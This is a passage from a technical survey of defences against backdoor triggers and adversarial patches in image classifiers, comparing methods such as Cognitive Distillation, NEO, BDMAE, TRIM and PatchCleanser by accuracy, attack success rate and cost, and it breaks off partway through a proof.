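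Huang and colleagues turned this weakness into a separate use. They trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and planted no backdoor. For each attribute they took the 0.5% of photographs with the smallest mask totals and checked which other attributes were unusually common among them. They scored the shift as

s = (P − P₀) / max(P₀, 1 − P₀)

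where P is an attribute's share in the selected photographs and P₀ its share in the whole collection. If 15% of all photographs showed blond hair and 90% of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.75 / 0.85, or about 0.88.

Blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores for gender. The network had learned to infer gender from them using only a small part of the photograph. Cognitive Distillation would therefore raise more false alarms for blond people with makeup than for others if it were used to detect triggers on this network. These errors would be worse than the same number of random ones because a door camera would keep stopping the same people.

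SentiNet's transplant test can rule out a trigger in some of these cases. Pasting the digit 3 onto a stop sign will rarely make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. But pasting glasses onto other faces would make the model classify most of them as "glasses", which is correct. For such a class, neither the size of the region nor its effect on other images distinguishes a trigger from legitimate evidence.

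### Whether image-wide triggers leave small patterns

Huang and colleagues conclude that a network learns the simplest clue that reveals a trigger and ignores the rest of it, even when the trigger covers the whole picture. They examined eleven attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Three used patches or a few scattered pixels, and the masks highlighted the key parts of those triggers. The other eight changed the entire picture, for example by blending in a cartoon cat or warping the image, but their masks were also small.

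"Small" here refers to the sum of the mask's values, not its area. When Huang and colleagues turned the soft masks into hard ones by keeping every pixel with a value above 0.05, the result covered about 40% of the picture, or about 410 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture. If the average mask value of those pixels were 0.1, their total would be only 41, much less than for a typical clean picture. The total can therefore be suspiciously low even when the pattern covers much of the image.

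To check that the rest of the trigger was unnecessary, they kept only the part inside the hard mask, restored the clean pixels outside it, and poisoned the training data with the resulting images. The attacks kept most of their success rate with these simplified triggers, and three of them, including the warping attack WaNet, did slightly better than with the full trigger.

This shows that a network can learn a working backdoor from about 40% of an image-wide trigger. It is weaker evidence about the original networks, because Huang and colleagues put the simplified triggers only in the training pictures and tested with the full ones. Each full trigger contains the simplified one, so it would be expected to work. A more direct test would run the original network on pictures with only the simplified trigger and count how often it predicts the target class.

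The WaNet result applies to a version of the attack with a finer warping grid. Huang and colleagues used this grid to raise the attack's success rate, because the usual settings were too weak when the attacker could only poison data.

An attacker can try to make the network depend on more of the trigger. Detection on CIFAR-10 got worse when Huang and colleagues enlarged the BadNets patch or made a blended trigger more visible, but the patch evaded detection only when it was about as large as the main object. When they trained networks with a penalty meant to spread sensitivity evenly over all pixels, the detection AUROC stayed above 80% for patches and for the blended trigger. Triggers that restyle the picture got larger masks, but their attack success rate fell to 40% or less.

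### Finding a sufficient part or the whole trigger

Part of an image is sufficient if the network produces the same output from that part alone. The trigger is everything the attacker added. Detecting an attack requires finding only a sufficient part, but repairing the image requires removing enough of the trigger that the rest no longer works.

Suppose a sticker has four corners, and the network predicts the target class whenever any one of them is present. The smallest mask that preserves the prediction keeps only one corner. The mask total is very low, so the detector correctly flags the image. But cutting out and repainting the masked area leaves the other three corners in place, and each of them still activates the backdoor. A search that finds a smaller mask therefore leaves more of the trigger in the repainted image.

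The kept pattern may not be a piece of the trigger in the ordinary sense. It is a mixture of faded picture and filler colour, and Huang and colleagues note that it need not consist of original pixels. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region in the space of the network's internal features, and an alternative trigger as any change to a picture that differs from the attacker's but moves the features into the same region. A search that only has to preserve the output could find such an alternative trigger.

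The Cognitive Distillation experiments show that the method can detect backdoored images, but they do not measure how accurately it locates the trigger. AUROC depends only on the mask totals, so an equally small mask in the wrong place would score just as well. The published examples do show masks on patch triggers, but a few examples cannot replace a measurement such as intersection over union, which would have been easy to compute because the researchers placed the patches themselves. The detection scores also do not measure how often using the mask to repair an image would restore its true label.

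*A Unified Framework for Backdoor Trigger Segmentation* (Xue, Qian and Xu, 2026) presents a newer method for finding the whole trigger. Segmentation here means deciding for each pixel whether it belongs to the trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who developed the repair method TRIM, describe the segmentation method's purpose as localizing diverse trigger regions. They count it among the approaches that do not both verify which regions cause the prediction and repair only those regions. An accurate outline of the trigger would still be valuable for repair, because a minimal mask does not provide one.

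### Refining a Grad-CAM region by evolutionary search

*Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches for a small rectangle instead of a free-form mask. Its CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter draws a rectangle around everything above 0.7 of the maximum in a Grad-CAM heatmap, then enlarges it. This rectangle is only a rough search area, so the threshold matters less than in Februus.

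Inside this area, the program places 40 random rectangles, each described by four numbers for its position, height and width. In every generation it makes a variant of each rectangle by adding 0.3 times the difference between two others. If a rectangle's left edge is at pixel 100 and the other two have theirs at 110 and 90, the variant's left edge is at 106. Each of the four numbers then has an even chance of taking the new value or keeping the old one. The program keeps whichever of the two rectangles scores higher on

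fitness = 1000 × flag + 1000 × flips − s² / S

The flag is 1 if covering the rectangle with the picture's average colour changes the network's label, and 0 otherwise. The flips are the share of ten clean pictures that get the suspect picture's label when the program pastes the rectangle onto them. The last term penalizes larger rectangles, where s is the rectangle's area and S is the picture's area. The score combines a removal test with SentiNet's transplant test.

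Suppose the trigger is a 40 × 40 pixel badge in a 160 × 160 pixel face photograph. A rectangle that fits the badge exactly scores 1,000 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,900 if covering it changes the predicted label and pasting it onto the ten clean pictures gives all of them the photograph's original label. A 100 × 100 pixel rectangle around the face might also pass both tests, but its size penalty is about 3,906, so its score is negative. If the search finds only negative scores, the filter accepts the photograph as clean. Otherwise, it pastes the best rectangle onto clean pictures once more and flags the photograph if more than half of them change to its original label.

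The size penalty is much weaker on small images. On a 32 × 32 pixel traffic sign, it cannot exceed 1,024, even for a rectangle that covers the whole image, so a large harmless region can keep a positive score. The filter then depends on the Grad-CAM area and the final pasting step to avoid a false alarm.

Zhou and colleagues tested three backdoored networks with patch triggers. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate. NEO is an earlier defence that covers blocks at random positions and pastes the suspicious ones onto clean pictures.

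| Defence | Traffic signs, ResNet-20 | Faces, VGG-16 | Faces, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% / 99.18% | 95.52% / 100% | 93.30% / 99.39% |
| STRIP | 77.66% / 55.04% | 95.45% / 0.19% | 89.10% / 15.55% |
| Februus | 77.02% / 0.49% | 89.59% / 92.83% | 75.56% / 3.48% |
| NEO | 73.69% / 12.93% | 81.68% / 13.96% | 72.11% / 7.21% |
| Evolutionary filter | 99.97% / 0% | 94.77% / 0% | 93.10% / 0.72% |

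The evolutionary filter stopped nearly every attack and hardly affected clean images. Februus failed on VGG-16, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the trigger's large size. Grad-CAM highlighted only part of the trigger, and the rest still activated the backdoor. On the other two networks, Februus removed the triggers but reduced clean accuracy by 18 to 23 points, similar to the losses Sun and colleagues measured.

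Pictures with several copies of the trigger show why detection is easier than repair. With three badges on a face, 50.9% of attacks still succeeded after Februus, because any badge it missed was enough to activate the backdoor. The evolutionary filter stopped all of these attacks because it needs to find only one badge that controls the prediction on other pictures, even if covering that badge alone would not change the original picture's label. When badge size varied at random, 0.38% of attacks got past the filter and 20.8% got past Februus.

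Some of this success depends on settings that a real defender would have to guess. Zhou and colleagues compared attack success rates for different numbers of rectangles and chose 40. On traffic signs, the rate was 15.49% with 10 rectangles and 3.21% with 20. A defender without triggered pictures could not make this comparison, but could use more rectangles to be safe.

The filter rejects triggered pictures but does not restore their labels. Zhou and colleagues also use the extracted rectangle to repair the network. They paste it onto two clean pictures per class, keep the correct labels and briefly retrain the network. The attack success rate was then 0% on all three. This is indirect evidence that the rectangles contain most of what matters in the trigger, but it does not measure how much the rectangles and the trigger overlap.

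Zhou and colleagues tested the search only on patches. Their repair experiments included image-wide triggers, but used the known triggers instead of extracting them. A rectangle poorly describes a trigger that covers the whole picture, and the size penalty makes the search less likely to find one. The pasting test also shares a limitation that Tang and colleagues exposed in SentiNet. A trigger that works only on images from one source class will change the predictions for few of the ten clean pictures.

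### Cost per image

Cognitive Distillation takes 100 forward passes and 100 backward passes to the input image, so it needs at least 100 times as much computation as a single Grad-CAM heatmap. If Grad-CAM took 5 milliseconds, Cognitive Distillation would take at least half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. The steps have to run one after another, so extra processors can handle more images at once but can't much reduce the time each image takes.

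The evolutionary filter needs even more runs of the network, although it uses gradients only for the initial heatmap. Scoring one rectangle takes 11 classifications, one with the rectangle covered and ten with it pasted. A generation of 40 rectangles takes 440, and a full search of 100 generations takes 44,440, including the starting set. The search stops early if the best score does not improve for ten generations. The search that Zhou and colleagues plot ended after 11 generations, or about 5,280 classifications, nearly nine times as many as SentiNet uses with three masks. A graphics processor can classify all the pictures in a generation together, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

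Nearly all of this computation goes into clean pictures, because the defender has to run the search on every picture that arrives. The search could keep up with a door camera that handles a few people a minute. For a car, it would be more practical as a second check on pictures that a faster detector has flagged, but then it could catch only the attacks that the faster detector flags.

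## Finding and removing triggers by repainting regions and querying the model

Many classifiers run on another company's servers. A customer sends in a picture and gets back a label, but cannot access the gradients that Grad-CAM and Cognitive Distillation use. The customer can still repaint parts of the picture and check whether the label changes. Suppose the service labels a stop sign with a sticker on it "speed limit". If repainting the pole leaves the label unchanged but repainting the sticker changes it to "stop", the customer has located the trigger and learned the sign's probable true label.

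Every such test costs a query, and a picture has far too many possible regions to test them all.

### Blocking random squares

*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) described an early black-box defence called NEO. It covers a square of the image with the image's dominant colour, which a small trigger is unlikely to share, and queries the network to see whether the label changes. It does this at 400 random positions.

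Covering a square can also change the predicted label by hiding part of the real object. To check for this, NEO pastes the original contents of each suspicious square onto clean pictures of the class predicted when the square was covered. For example, if covering a square changed the prediction from "speed limit" to "stop", NEO pastes the square's original contents onto clean stop signs and counts how many change their label.

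This is close to SentiNet's transplant test, but the choice of test pictures makes it possible to detect triggers that work on only one class, which SentiNet missed. A trigger that works only on stop signs changes the prediction for few pictures in a mixed set but for nearly all pictures in a set of stop signs. When Udeshi and colleagues planted backdoors tied to one class, NEO missed them with a mixed set. With pictures from the newly predicted class, it detected 100% of triggered handwritten digits and 91% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures. The CIFAR-10 trigger also worked on 47% of pictures from other classes, so it was much less class-specific than the one Tang and colleagues used. The defender also needs labelled clean pictures of every class.

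In each main test, 50 of 500 pictures had a trigger. On US traffic signs, blocking alone flagged 40 of the 50, along with 15 clean signs. The pasting step reduced these counts to 38 correct detections and 8 false alarms. On faces, it removed all 39 false alarms and kept all 43 correct detections. In a separate test on 547 stop signs, restored accuracy was 74% to 81%, depending on the trigger, compared with 92% on the same signs without a trigger.

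NEO's search is slow because a randomly placed square rarely covers the trigger. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 40 × 40 square has 34,225 possible positions, and only 81 of them fully cover a 32 × 32 sticker. NEO would need 423 tries on average to cover the sticker, and 400 tries would succeed about 61% of the time. For a 16 × 16 sticker and a 20 × 20 square, the average rises to 1,681. Covering part of a trigger may be enough to disable it, but the defender also has to guess how large the square should be.

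Once NEO finds a trigger, it stores the position and checks only that place in later pictures, which saves time if the attacker always puts the trigger in the same place. Until it finds one, NEO runs the full search on every clean picture. Udeshi and colleagues highlight a time of 4.4 milliseconds per picture, which matches a run on handwritten digits in which the first trigger came early. In a run on traffic signs where the first trigger came four fifths of the way through, the 500 pictures took 33,060 seconds, or about 66 seconds each.

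### Hiding three quarters of the picture

Sun and colleagues argue that this kind of search does not scale to large pictures or to irregular triggers, which may still work when a square hides only part of them. Their defence, BDMAE, hides most of the picture at once and uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct pictures from a small visible part. A suitable one, trained on ImageNet, is publicly available, so the defender does not have to train anything or collect clean pictures.

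The autoencoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide. BDMAE hides a random 75% of the cells (147 of 196), and the autoencoder repaints them from the other 49. The repainted image usually still shows the object, but it doesn't show a sticker that was hidden, because nothing in the visible cells suggests there was one. Each mask has a 75% chance of hiding any given cell, so 25 masks are enough to collect evidence about the whole grid.

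BDMAE queries the network on each repainted picture and calculates a label score for each cell:

label score = masks that hid the cell and changed the label / all masks

In a 2 × 2 grid, for example, the sticker on the stop sign is again in the bottom right quarter, and each mask hides three of the four quarters.

| Quarter left visible | Label after repainting | Changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Stop | Yes |
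| Top right | Stop | Yes |
| Bottom left | Stop | Yes |
| Bottom right | Speed limit | No |

Three masks hid the bottom right quarter, and all three changed the label, so its score is 3/4. Three masks also hid the top left quarter, but one of them left the sticker visible and did not change the label, so that quarter scores 2/4. The other two harmless quarters also score 2/4.

On the full grid, the gap is similar. If the trigger fits in one cell and the label changes whenever a mask hides it, that cell scores 0.75 on average and any other cell scores 0.56. In this ideal case, no harmless cell can score higher than the trigger's cell, because every mask that counts towards a harmless cell's score also hides the trigger. In practice, repainting sometimes changes the label for other reasons, and Sun and colleagues describe the scores at this stage as very noisy.

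Larger triggers weaken the label score. The 32 × 32 pixel sticker touches between four and nine cells. A random mask hides all of four given cells 31% of the time, but all of nine only 7% of the time, or in about two of the 25 masks. If any visible piece of the sticker still activates the backdoor, most masks leave the label unchanged and don't help locate the sticker.

BDMAE therefore also calculates an image score, which does not depend on the network's predictions. The 25 masks are divided into five groups of five, chosen so that each group hides every cell at least once. From each group, BDMAE assembles a picture made entirely of repainted cells and compares it with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures similarity in brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. A cell's image score is 1 minus its similarity, averaged over the five groups.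 The score is high where the autoencoder failed to reproduce the original content, which should happen where there is a sticker.

The two scores suit different triggers. On CIFAR-10 with a single coloured pixel as the trigger, restored accuracy was 91.0% with the label score alone and 73.4% with the image score alone.

### From noisy scores to a repaired picture

BDMAE refines each score over ten rounds. In each round, it takes the highest-scoring cells, repaints half of them and queries the network. If the label changes, it adds 0.05 to each cell in the repainted half and subtracts 0.05 from each cell in the other half. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse.

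If a cell contains the trigger, its score rises in every round, because the label changes when BDMAE repaints that cell and stays the same when BDMAE repaints the other half. After ten rounds, the cell's score has risen by 0.5. A harmless cell's score rises in some rounds and falls in others, so it changes much less.

BDMAE tends to repaint a half that forms one connected patch, because triggers are usually connected. Such a patch is more likely than a scattered mask to hide the whole of a sticker that covers several cells. BDMAE starts with the highest-scoring cell and adds others one at a time. A cell next to one already chosen gets a bonus of 0.5, so a neighbouring cell with a score of 0.4 counts as 0.9 and ranks ahead of a distant cell with 0.7. BDMAE then multiplies each total by a random number between 0 and 1 to keep some variety in the selection.

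Finally, BDMAE averages the label score and the image score and applies five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4 in steps of 0.05. For each threshold, the autoencoder repaints the cells that score at or above it, and BDMAE averages the results. A cell with a score of 0.52 exceeds three thresholds, so its final content is the average of three repaints. Cells that score below 0.4 keep their original pixels.

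If more than 49 cells (25%) reach the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five thresholds until no more than 49 do. This limit protects clean images from excessive repainting. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger, clean accuracy was 61.8% with the limit and 52.8% without it.

The procedure takes 47 queries per picture at these settings: one for the original, 25 for the random masks, 10 for each of the two scores, and one for the final result. NEO's search takes more than 400.

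### What BDMAE costs on clean pictures

Sun and colleagues tested two sizes of autoencoder, Base and Large. The triggers were patches of one to nine pixels and, on the larger images, 15 × 15 pixel icons as well. The table lists the figure for Base first, then Large.

| Pictures | Clean accuracy without a defence | Clean accuracy with BDMAE | Restored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.5% / 92.7% | 90.8% / 91.1% |
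| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 98.2% / 98.4% | 95.3% / 96.0% |
| Faces, 170 people | 95.5% | 91.3% / 92.9% | 92.0% / 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 79.9% / 83.9% | 81.1% / 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 61.7% / 72.6% | 70.1% / 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 59.0% / 69.5% | 67.9% / 73.9% |

BDMAE repairs nearly all small images that contain triggers and hardly affects clean ones. In the same tests, it did far better than Februus on traffic signs, although Februus had access to the network's weights.

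BDMAE is much less attractive on ImageNet. With 100 classes, clean accuracy falls by 23.3 points with the Base autoencoder and 12.8 with the Large one, even though both were trained on ImageNet pictures. With 50 classes and the Large autoencoder, triggers would have to appear in about 13% of all pictures before BDMAE prevented more errors than it caused, compared with about 0.1% on German traffic signs.

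The number of classes can't be the only reason, since the face network has 170 and loses far less. The image score also contributes, because the autoencoder often gets fine details wrong on large photographs, which lowers the similarity even where there is no trigger. With the label score alone, the Large autoencoder kept clean accuracy at about 76% on the 50-class subset, nearly 4 points higher than with both scores. It also restored slightly more of the triggered pictures. But dropping the image score would remove some protection against large triggers.

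Sun and colleagues report that on a clean 50-class ImageNet network, BDMAE reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 61.8% with Base and to 72.5% with Large. These results contradict their statement that BDMAE leaves accuracy on networks without a backdoor almost unchanged. BDMAE is meant for users who do not know whether their network has a backdoor, and most of them would suffer this loss for no benefit.

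### Testing whole objects

TRIM, the repair method by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, uses regions that follow the outlines in the picture rather than the cells of a fixed grid, which cut across both stickers and objects. It needs only the classifier's predictions and no clean pictures.

TRIM starts with Segment Anything, a general network that outlines the regions of a picture without instructions about what to find. On a stickered stop sign, it might outline the sign, each letter, the pole, the sky and the sticker. TRIM discards very small regions, merges regions that largely overlap, and drops any larger than 25% of the picture. This leaves about 52 regions in a typical ImageNet photograph and about four in a CIFAR-10 picture, which TRIM first enlarges to 224 × 224 pixels.

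TRIM then repaints one region at a time, each time starting from the original picture, and queries the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM flags the region. After testing all the regions, it merges the flagged ones into one mask, repaints the original picture once within this mask, and reports the classifier's label for the result.

A cache reduces the number of tests. A second, independent network converts each region into a list of numbers, z, that describes its appearance. TRIM stores these lists with its verdicts and compares each new region with the stored ones:

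similarity = exp(−γ ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and γ sets how quickly the similarity falls as they differ. When it is above 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier result instead of repainting the region and querying the model. Once TRIM has flagged a yellow sticker, it can recognize the same sticker elsewhere in a later picture, which NEO could not do from the position it remembers. After 1,000 pictures, TRIM still had to test only 10.23% of the regions in CIFAR-10 pictures and 27.66% in ImageNet photographs.

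### What a label change does not prove

Repainting the digit 3 on a clean speed-limit sign can change the label from "30" to "80" or something else, because the model correctly relies on that digit. A label change alone therefore doesn't show that the repainted region contained a trigger, since every correctly classified image has regions that affect its label.

NEO distinguishes a trigger from the real object by pasting the region onto other pictures, which requires clean examples. BDMAE has no clean examples and relies on repainting the image well. If its autoencoder can rebuild the real object from a quarter of the picture, the label changes only when the repainting removes a trigger. The ImageNet results suggest that this reconstruction often fails when the class depends on fine detail.

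TRIM relies mainly on size to avoid removing legitimate content. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy exclude large regions because these probably show the main object or the background. This protects a whole stop sign, for example, but not small details that rightly decide the class, such as a digit or a pair of glasses, and TRIM has no further check for those.

The illustrated examples do not settle the matter. In one, TRIM repaints the letters and poles of a stop sign one after another, and the label does not change until it repaints the trigger. The trigger kept the label fixed while TRIM repainted everything else. A clean sign is a harder case because it has no trigger to keep the label fixed.

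A sticker can also control the prediction of a network that has no backdoor. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran TRIM on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a hat with the word "bicycle". These words fool some ordinary networks that have learned to rely on text. In the published examples, removing the words with TRIM restored the correct labels. A flagged region therefore doesn't prove that someone tampered with the network, although removing it can still be useful.

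Another approach looks for the trigger without querying the classifier. *BDFirewall* (2025) trains a segmentation network to separate highly visible triggers from the surrounding content, and a second network then repaints the region. This avoids mistaking a digit for a trigger just because the digit affects the prediction. However, a sticker can stand out from its surroundings without affecting the prediction, so such a method may also repaint harmless stickers.

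A region can also contain a trigger even if repainting it leaves the label unchanged. If two stickers on a sign both activate the same backdoor, repainting either one leaves the other to produce the target label, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe a related weakness, in which a dominant trigger hides a weaker one. In their illustrated example, the two triggers have different target classes, so removing the dominant one changes the label. This makes it easier to detect than one of two triggers with the same target. TRIM still reduced the attack success rate from 91.56% to 3.45% in a CIFAR-10 test with two triggers.

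BDMAE should handle two stickers better, because a random mask hides both more than half the time if each sticker fits in one cell.

### TRIM's results

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes that are easy to tell apart. They compared TRIM with ShrinkPad and ZIP, which alter the whole picture, and with FLARE, which looks for poisoned pictures. The table shows averages over the five attacks.

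| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | ImageNet-10: clean accuracy | ImageNet-10: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.89% | 97.94% | 81.58% | 78.45% |
| ShrinkPad | 73.34% | 8.82% | 62.99% | 38.39% |
| ZIP | 80.19% | 35.23% | 61.49% | 42.61% |
| FLARE | 70.42% | 18.62% | 60.20% | 13.52% |
| TRIM | 85.83% | 3.77% | 76.81% | 5.06% |

TRIM has the lowest attack success rate and the highest clean accuracy on both datasets. It still lowers clean accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet-10.

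Dynamic, one of the five ImageNet-10 attacks, is a poor test of TRIM because its trigger succeeded on only 10.46% of pictures without a defence. With ten classes, about 10% of pictures already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would give much the same figure if the count includes them. When Dynamic is excluded, TRIM lowers the average success rate from 95.45% to 4.85%, slightly better than the published result.

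The comparison leaves out restored accuracy. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy plot it for several attacks and describe it as stable when the share of poisoned training images varies from 5% to 20%, but their main tables do not include it.

A further test, on untargeted attacks, raises a question about how the study measured attack success. The attacker in such an attack wants any wrong label, so the study counts every incorrect prediction as a success. With TRIM running, the success rate for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 was 2.32%, which would mean that the network labelled 97.68% of triggered images correctly. Yet it labelled only 76.15% of clean images correctly. The patch may draw the repainting away from the real object, but this could hardly explain a gap of more than 20 points.

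The size of the triggers on photographs is also unclear. The results are labelled as using 3 × 3 pixel triggers on both sets. Such a trigger covers 441 pixels on an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture but would cover only nine on a 256 × 256 photograph, and the smallest region TRIM kept in its sensitivity tests was 32 pixels. The triggers on photographs were probably larger than 3 × 3, as one of those tests used a 24 × 24 patch.

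TRIM worked better on larger patches. With 7 × 7 pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over three attacks was 1.07%. TRIM takes its regions from the outlines in the picture, and a larger square is probably easier to outline as a whole. Lin and colleagues found the opposite for saliency maps, which often failed to cover all of a large trigger.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not compare TRIM with BDMAE, its closest predecessor. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE lost less than 1 point of clean accuracy in its own tests, while TRIM lost 6. TRIM may lose less than BDMAE when there are many classes. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, TRIM's effect on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.3, while BDMAE lost at least 12.8 points on 100 ImageNet classes. The tests used different pictures, networks and triggers, so they can't show which method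 is better.

### Settings that can ruin clean accuracy

TRIM's results depend heavily on the segmentation ratio, which controls how many candidate regions it may repaint, and on the similarity it requires before reusing a cached verdict. The following figures come from a subset of ImageNet-10, where clean accuracy was 79.11% and the attack success rate was 90.7% without a defence.

| Setting | Value | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
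|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation ratio | 0.15 | 78.5% | 3.6% |
| Segmentation ratio | 0.35 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| Segmentation ratio | 0.50 | 38.2% | 12.1% |
| Required similarity | 0.95 | 73.1% | 6.4% |
| Required similarity | 0.90 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| Required similarity | 0.80 | 24.9% | 11.8% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy conclude that TRIM is robust across a wide range of settings. That reasonably describes the attack success rate, but clean accuracy falls by half or more within the tested range. Allowing more repainting made attacks slightly more successful, perhaps because TRIM then removed parts of the real object.

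Because of the cache, if TRIM flags a harmless letter by mistake, it repaints similar letters in later pictures without testing them. When the required similarity is low, one mistake affects many different regions, which would explain why clean accuracy drops to 24.9%.

The 25% size limit was a compromise between two kinds of failure. With a limit of 10%, TRIM missed more triggers, and 10.5% of attacks on ImageNet-10 succeeded. The success rate was 10.6% with no limit and about 3% with limits between 20% and 30%. Finding this range requires triggered pictures, which a real defender does not have, although the best values were similar on both sets of pictures.

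### Classical and diffusion inpainting

TRIM repaints small images with the Telea algorithm, a method from 2004. The algorithm fills the removed region from the edge inwards, giving each missing pixel a weighted average of known pixels nearby. If three neighbours have brightness 200, 180 and 100 and weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new pixel gets 174. This works well when a sticker covers plain red paint, but it cannot reconstruct a hidden letter because averaging the surrounding pixels does not reproduce the letter's strokes.

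For larger photographs, TRIM uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. It starts with random noise inside the hole and turns it into content that fits the rest of the picture and a short text prompt, leaving the pixels outside the hole unchanged. The result can contain new edges and textures. Any plausible content without the trigger is enough to test a region, even if it differs from the original. The final repaint is more demanding because an invented detail could change the class.

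Regenerating the entire image increases this danger. Sun and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds a little noise to the whole image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. DiffPure changed people's facial features and often left the triggers in place. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, about 16% of attacks still succeeded after DiffPure, compared with less than 1% after BDMAE.

Diffusion is also slow. On a powerful desktop graphics card, one diffusion repaint took 5.87 seconds, while the Telea algorithm took 0.02 seconds. Repainting each of 52 regions with diffusion would take about five minutes per photograph, or nearly a minute and a half with a cache that skips 72% of them.

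Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy nevertheless report total times of about 7 seconds per photograph. That time roughly fits a run that tests the regions with the classical method and uses diffusion once, for the final repaint. But they describe TRIM as using diffusion for the tests too, which would take far longer unless the program repaints many regions together.

Faster components could shorten this process. Segment Anything takes 0.53 seconds per picture, while a smaller model called MobileSAM takes 0.022. Outlining, describing, repainting and querying 52 regions one after another would take about 4 seconds using MobileSAM and classical inpainting with an empty cache, or about 2 seconds with a full one. Processing the regions in batches would be faster still. But the published attack success rates for photographs were measured with the slower components, so it is unknown how well the faster version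 would work on photographs.

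## Defences shared with adversarial patches

A small sticker can control the label a network gives an image even if the network has no backdoor, as the toaster patch did in the SentiNet tests. Researchers have built many defences against such adversarial patches, and some could in principle remove backdoor triggers too.

### How a patch differs from a trigger

The stamping formula describes both attacks, since each replaces a small region of the picture and overrides the rest. They differ in what the attacker adjusts. The maker of a patch takes the network's weights θ as given and searches for a pattern t. The maker of a backdoor chooses t freely and then adjusts θ:

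patch: find the t that maximizes loss(f(x'), y)

backdoor: find the θ that minimizes loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(x'), target class)

Here f is the network, x the clean picture, x' the stamped picture and y the true label. The loss is high when the network's output is far from the given label. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) made patches this way against object detectors, which are networks that find and label several objects in a picture. In each of 200 steps, they changed every value in the patch by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss.

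This search affects what the patch looks like. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, measured the entropy of patches, which is high when pixel values are hard to predict:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A plain square has an entropy of 0 bits, a black-and-white checkerboard has 1 bit, and noise spread evenly over 256 brightness levels has 8. The patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than pieces of ordinary photographs. When the researchers optimized a patch from a plain starting image, its entropy soon rose almost to that of random noise. Limiting the entropy hid the patch from their detector but also made the attack much weaker.

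A backdoor trigger can look ordinary without becoming less effective, because training can make a network respond to a plain yellow note as strongly as to noise. A defence that relies only on the region being small should therefore work against both backdoor triggers and adversarial patches, while one that looks for unnatural patterns may miss an ordinary sticker.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

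*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a defence that makes no assumptions about the patch's appearance. It covers parts of the image with blank rectangles and compares the resulting labels, so it needs only black-box access. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to images with several labels, describes it as the state of the art among certified patch defences for single-label classifiers. A mathematical proof guarantees a certified defence's results under stated conditions.

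The defender starts with an upper estimate of the patch's size. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the step s from one mask to the next and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For the 224 × 224 pixel stop sign with its 32 × 32 sticker, using six masks in each direction gives a spacing of s = 33 pixels and a mask width of m = 64 pixels. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge of the picture. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the picture. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, one less than the width of the sticker, so at least one mask covers the whole sticker wherever it is.

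The program then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask separately and records the 36 labels. If they all agree, it returns that label.
2. If they do not, it takes the most common label as the majority label. Every mask that produced a different label is a disagreer.
3. It keeps a disagreer in place, adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and records the labels. If they all match the disagreer's own label, it returns that label. Otherwise it discards the disagreer and tries the next one.
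4. If no disagreer passes, it returns the majority label.

The second round tests whether a first-round mask whose label differed from the majority has removed the patch. If it has, the rest of the image is clean, and adding a second mask should not change the label. If it has not, one of the second masks will cover the patch and probably change the label.

PatchCleanser usually needs only the first 36 queries for a clean picture, but the worst case takes 1,296. On ImageNet photographs, a vision transformer took 672 milliseconds per picture with PatchCleanser, up from 17 without it. Using only four masks reduced the time to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger, and the share of pictures covered by the guarantee fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

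### Why the guarantee also holds for backdoors

Xiang and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser returns the true label of an attacked picture if two conditions hold:

- Covering: at least one mask covers the whole patch.
- Two-mask correctness: the network gives the clean version of the picture its true label under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice.

The proof is short. Let C be a mask that covers the patch. With C in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so two-mask correctness makes every label computed with C in place true. The program can return a label in three ways:

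- All the labels in the first round agree. One of them comes from C, so the shared label is true.
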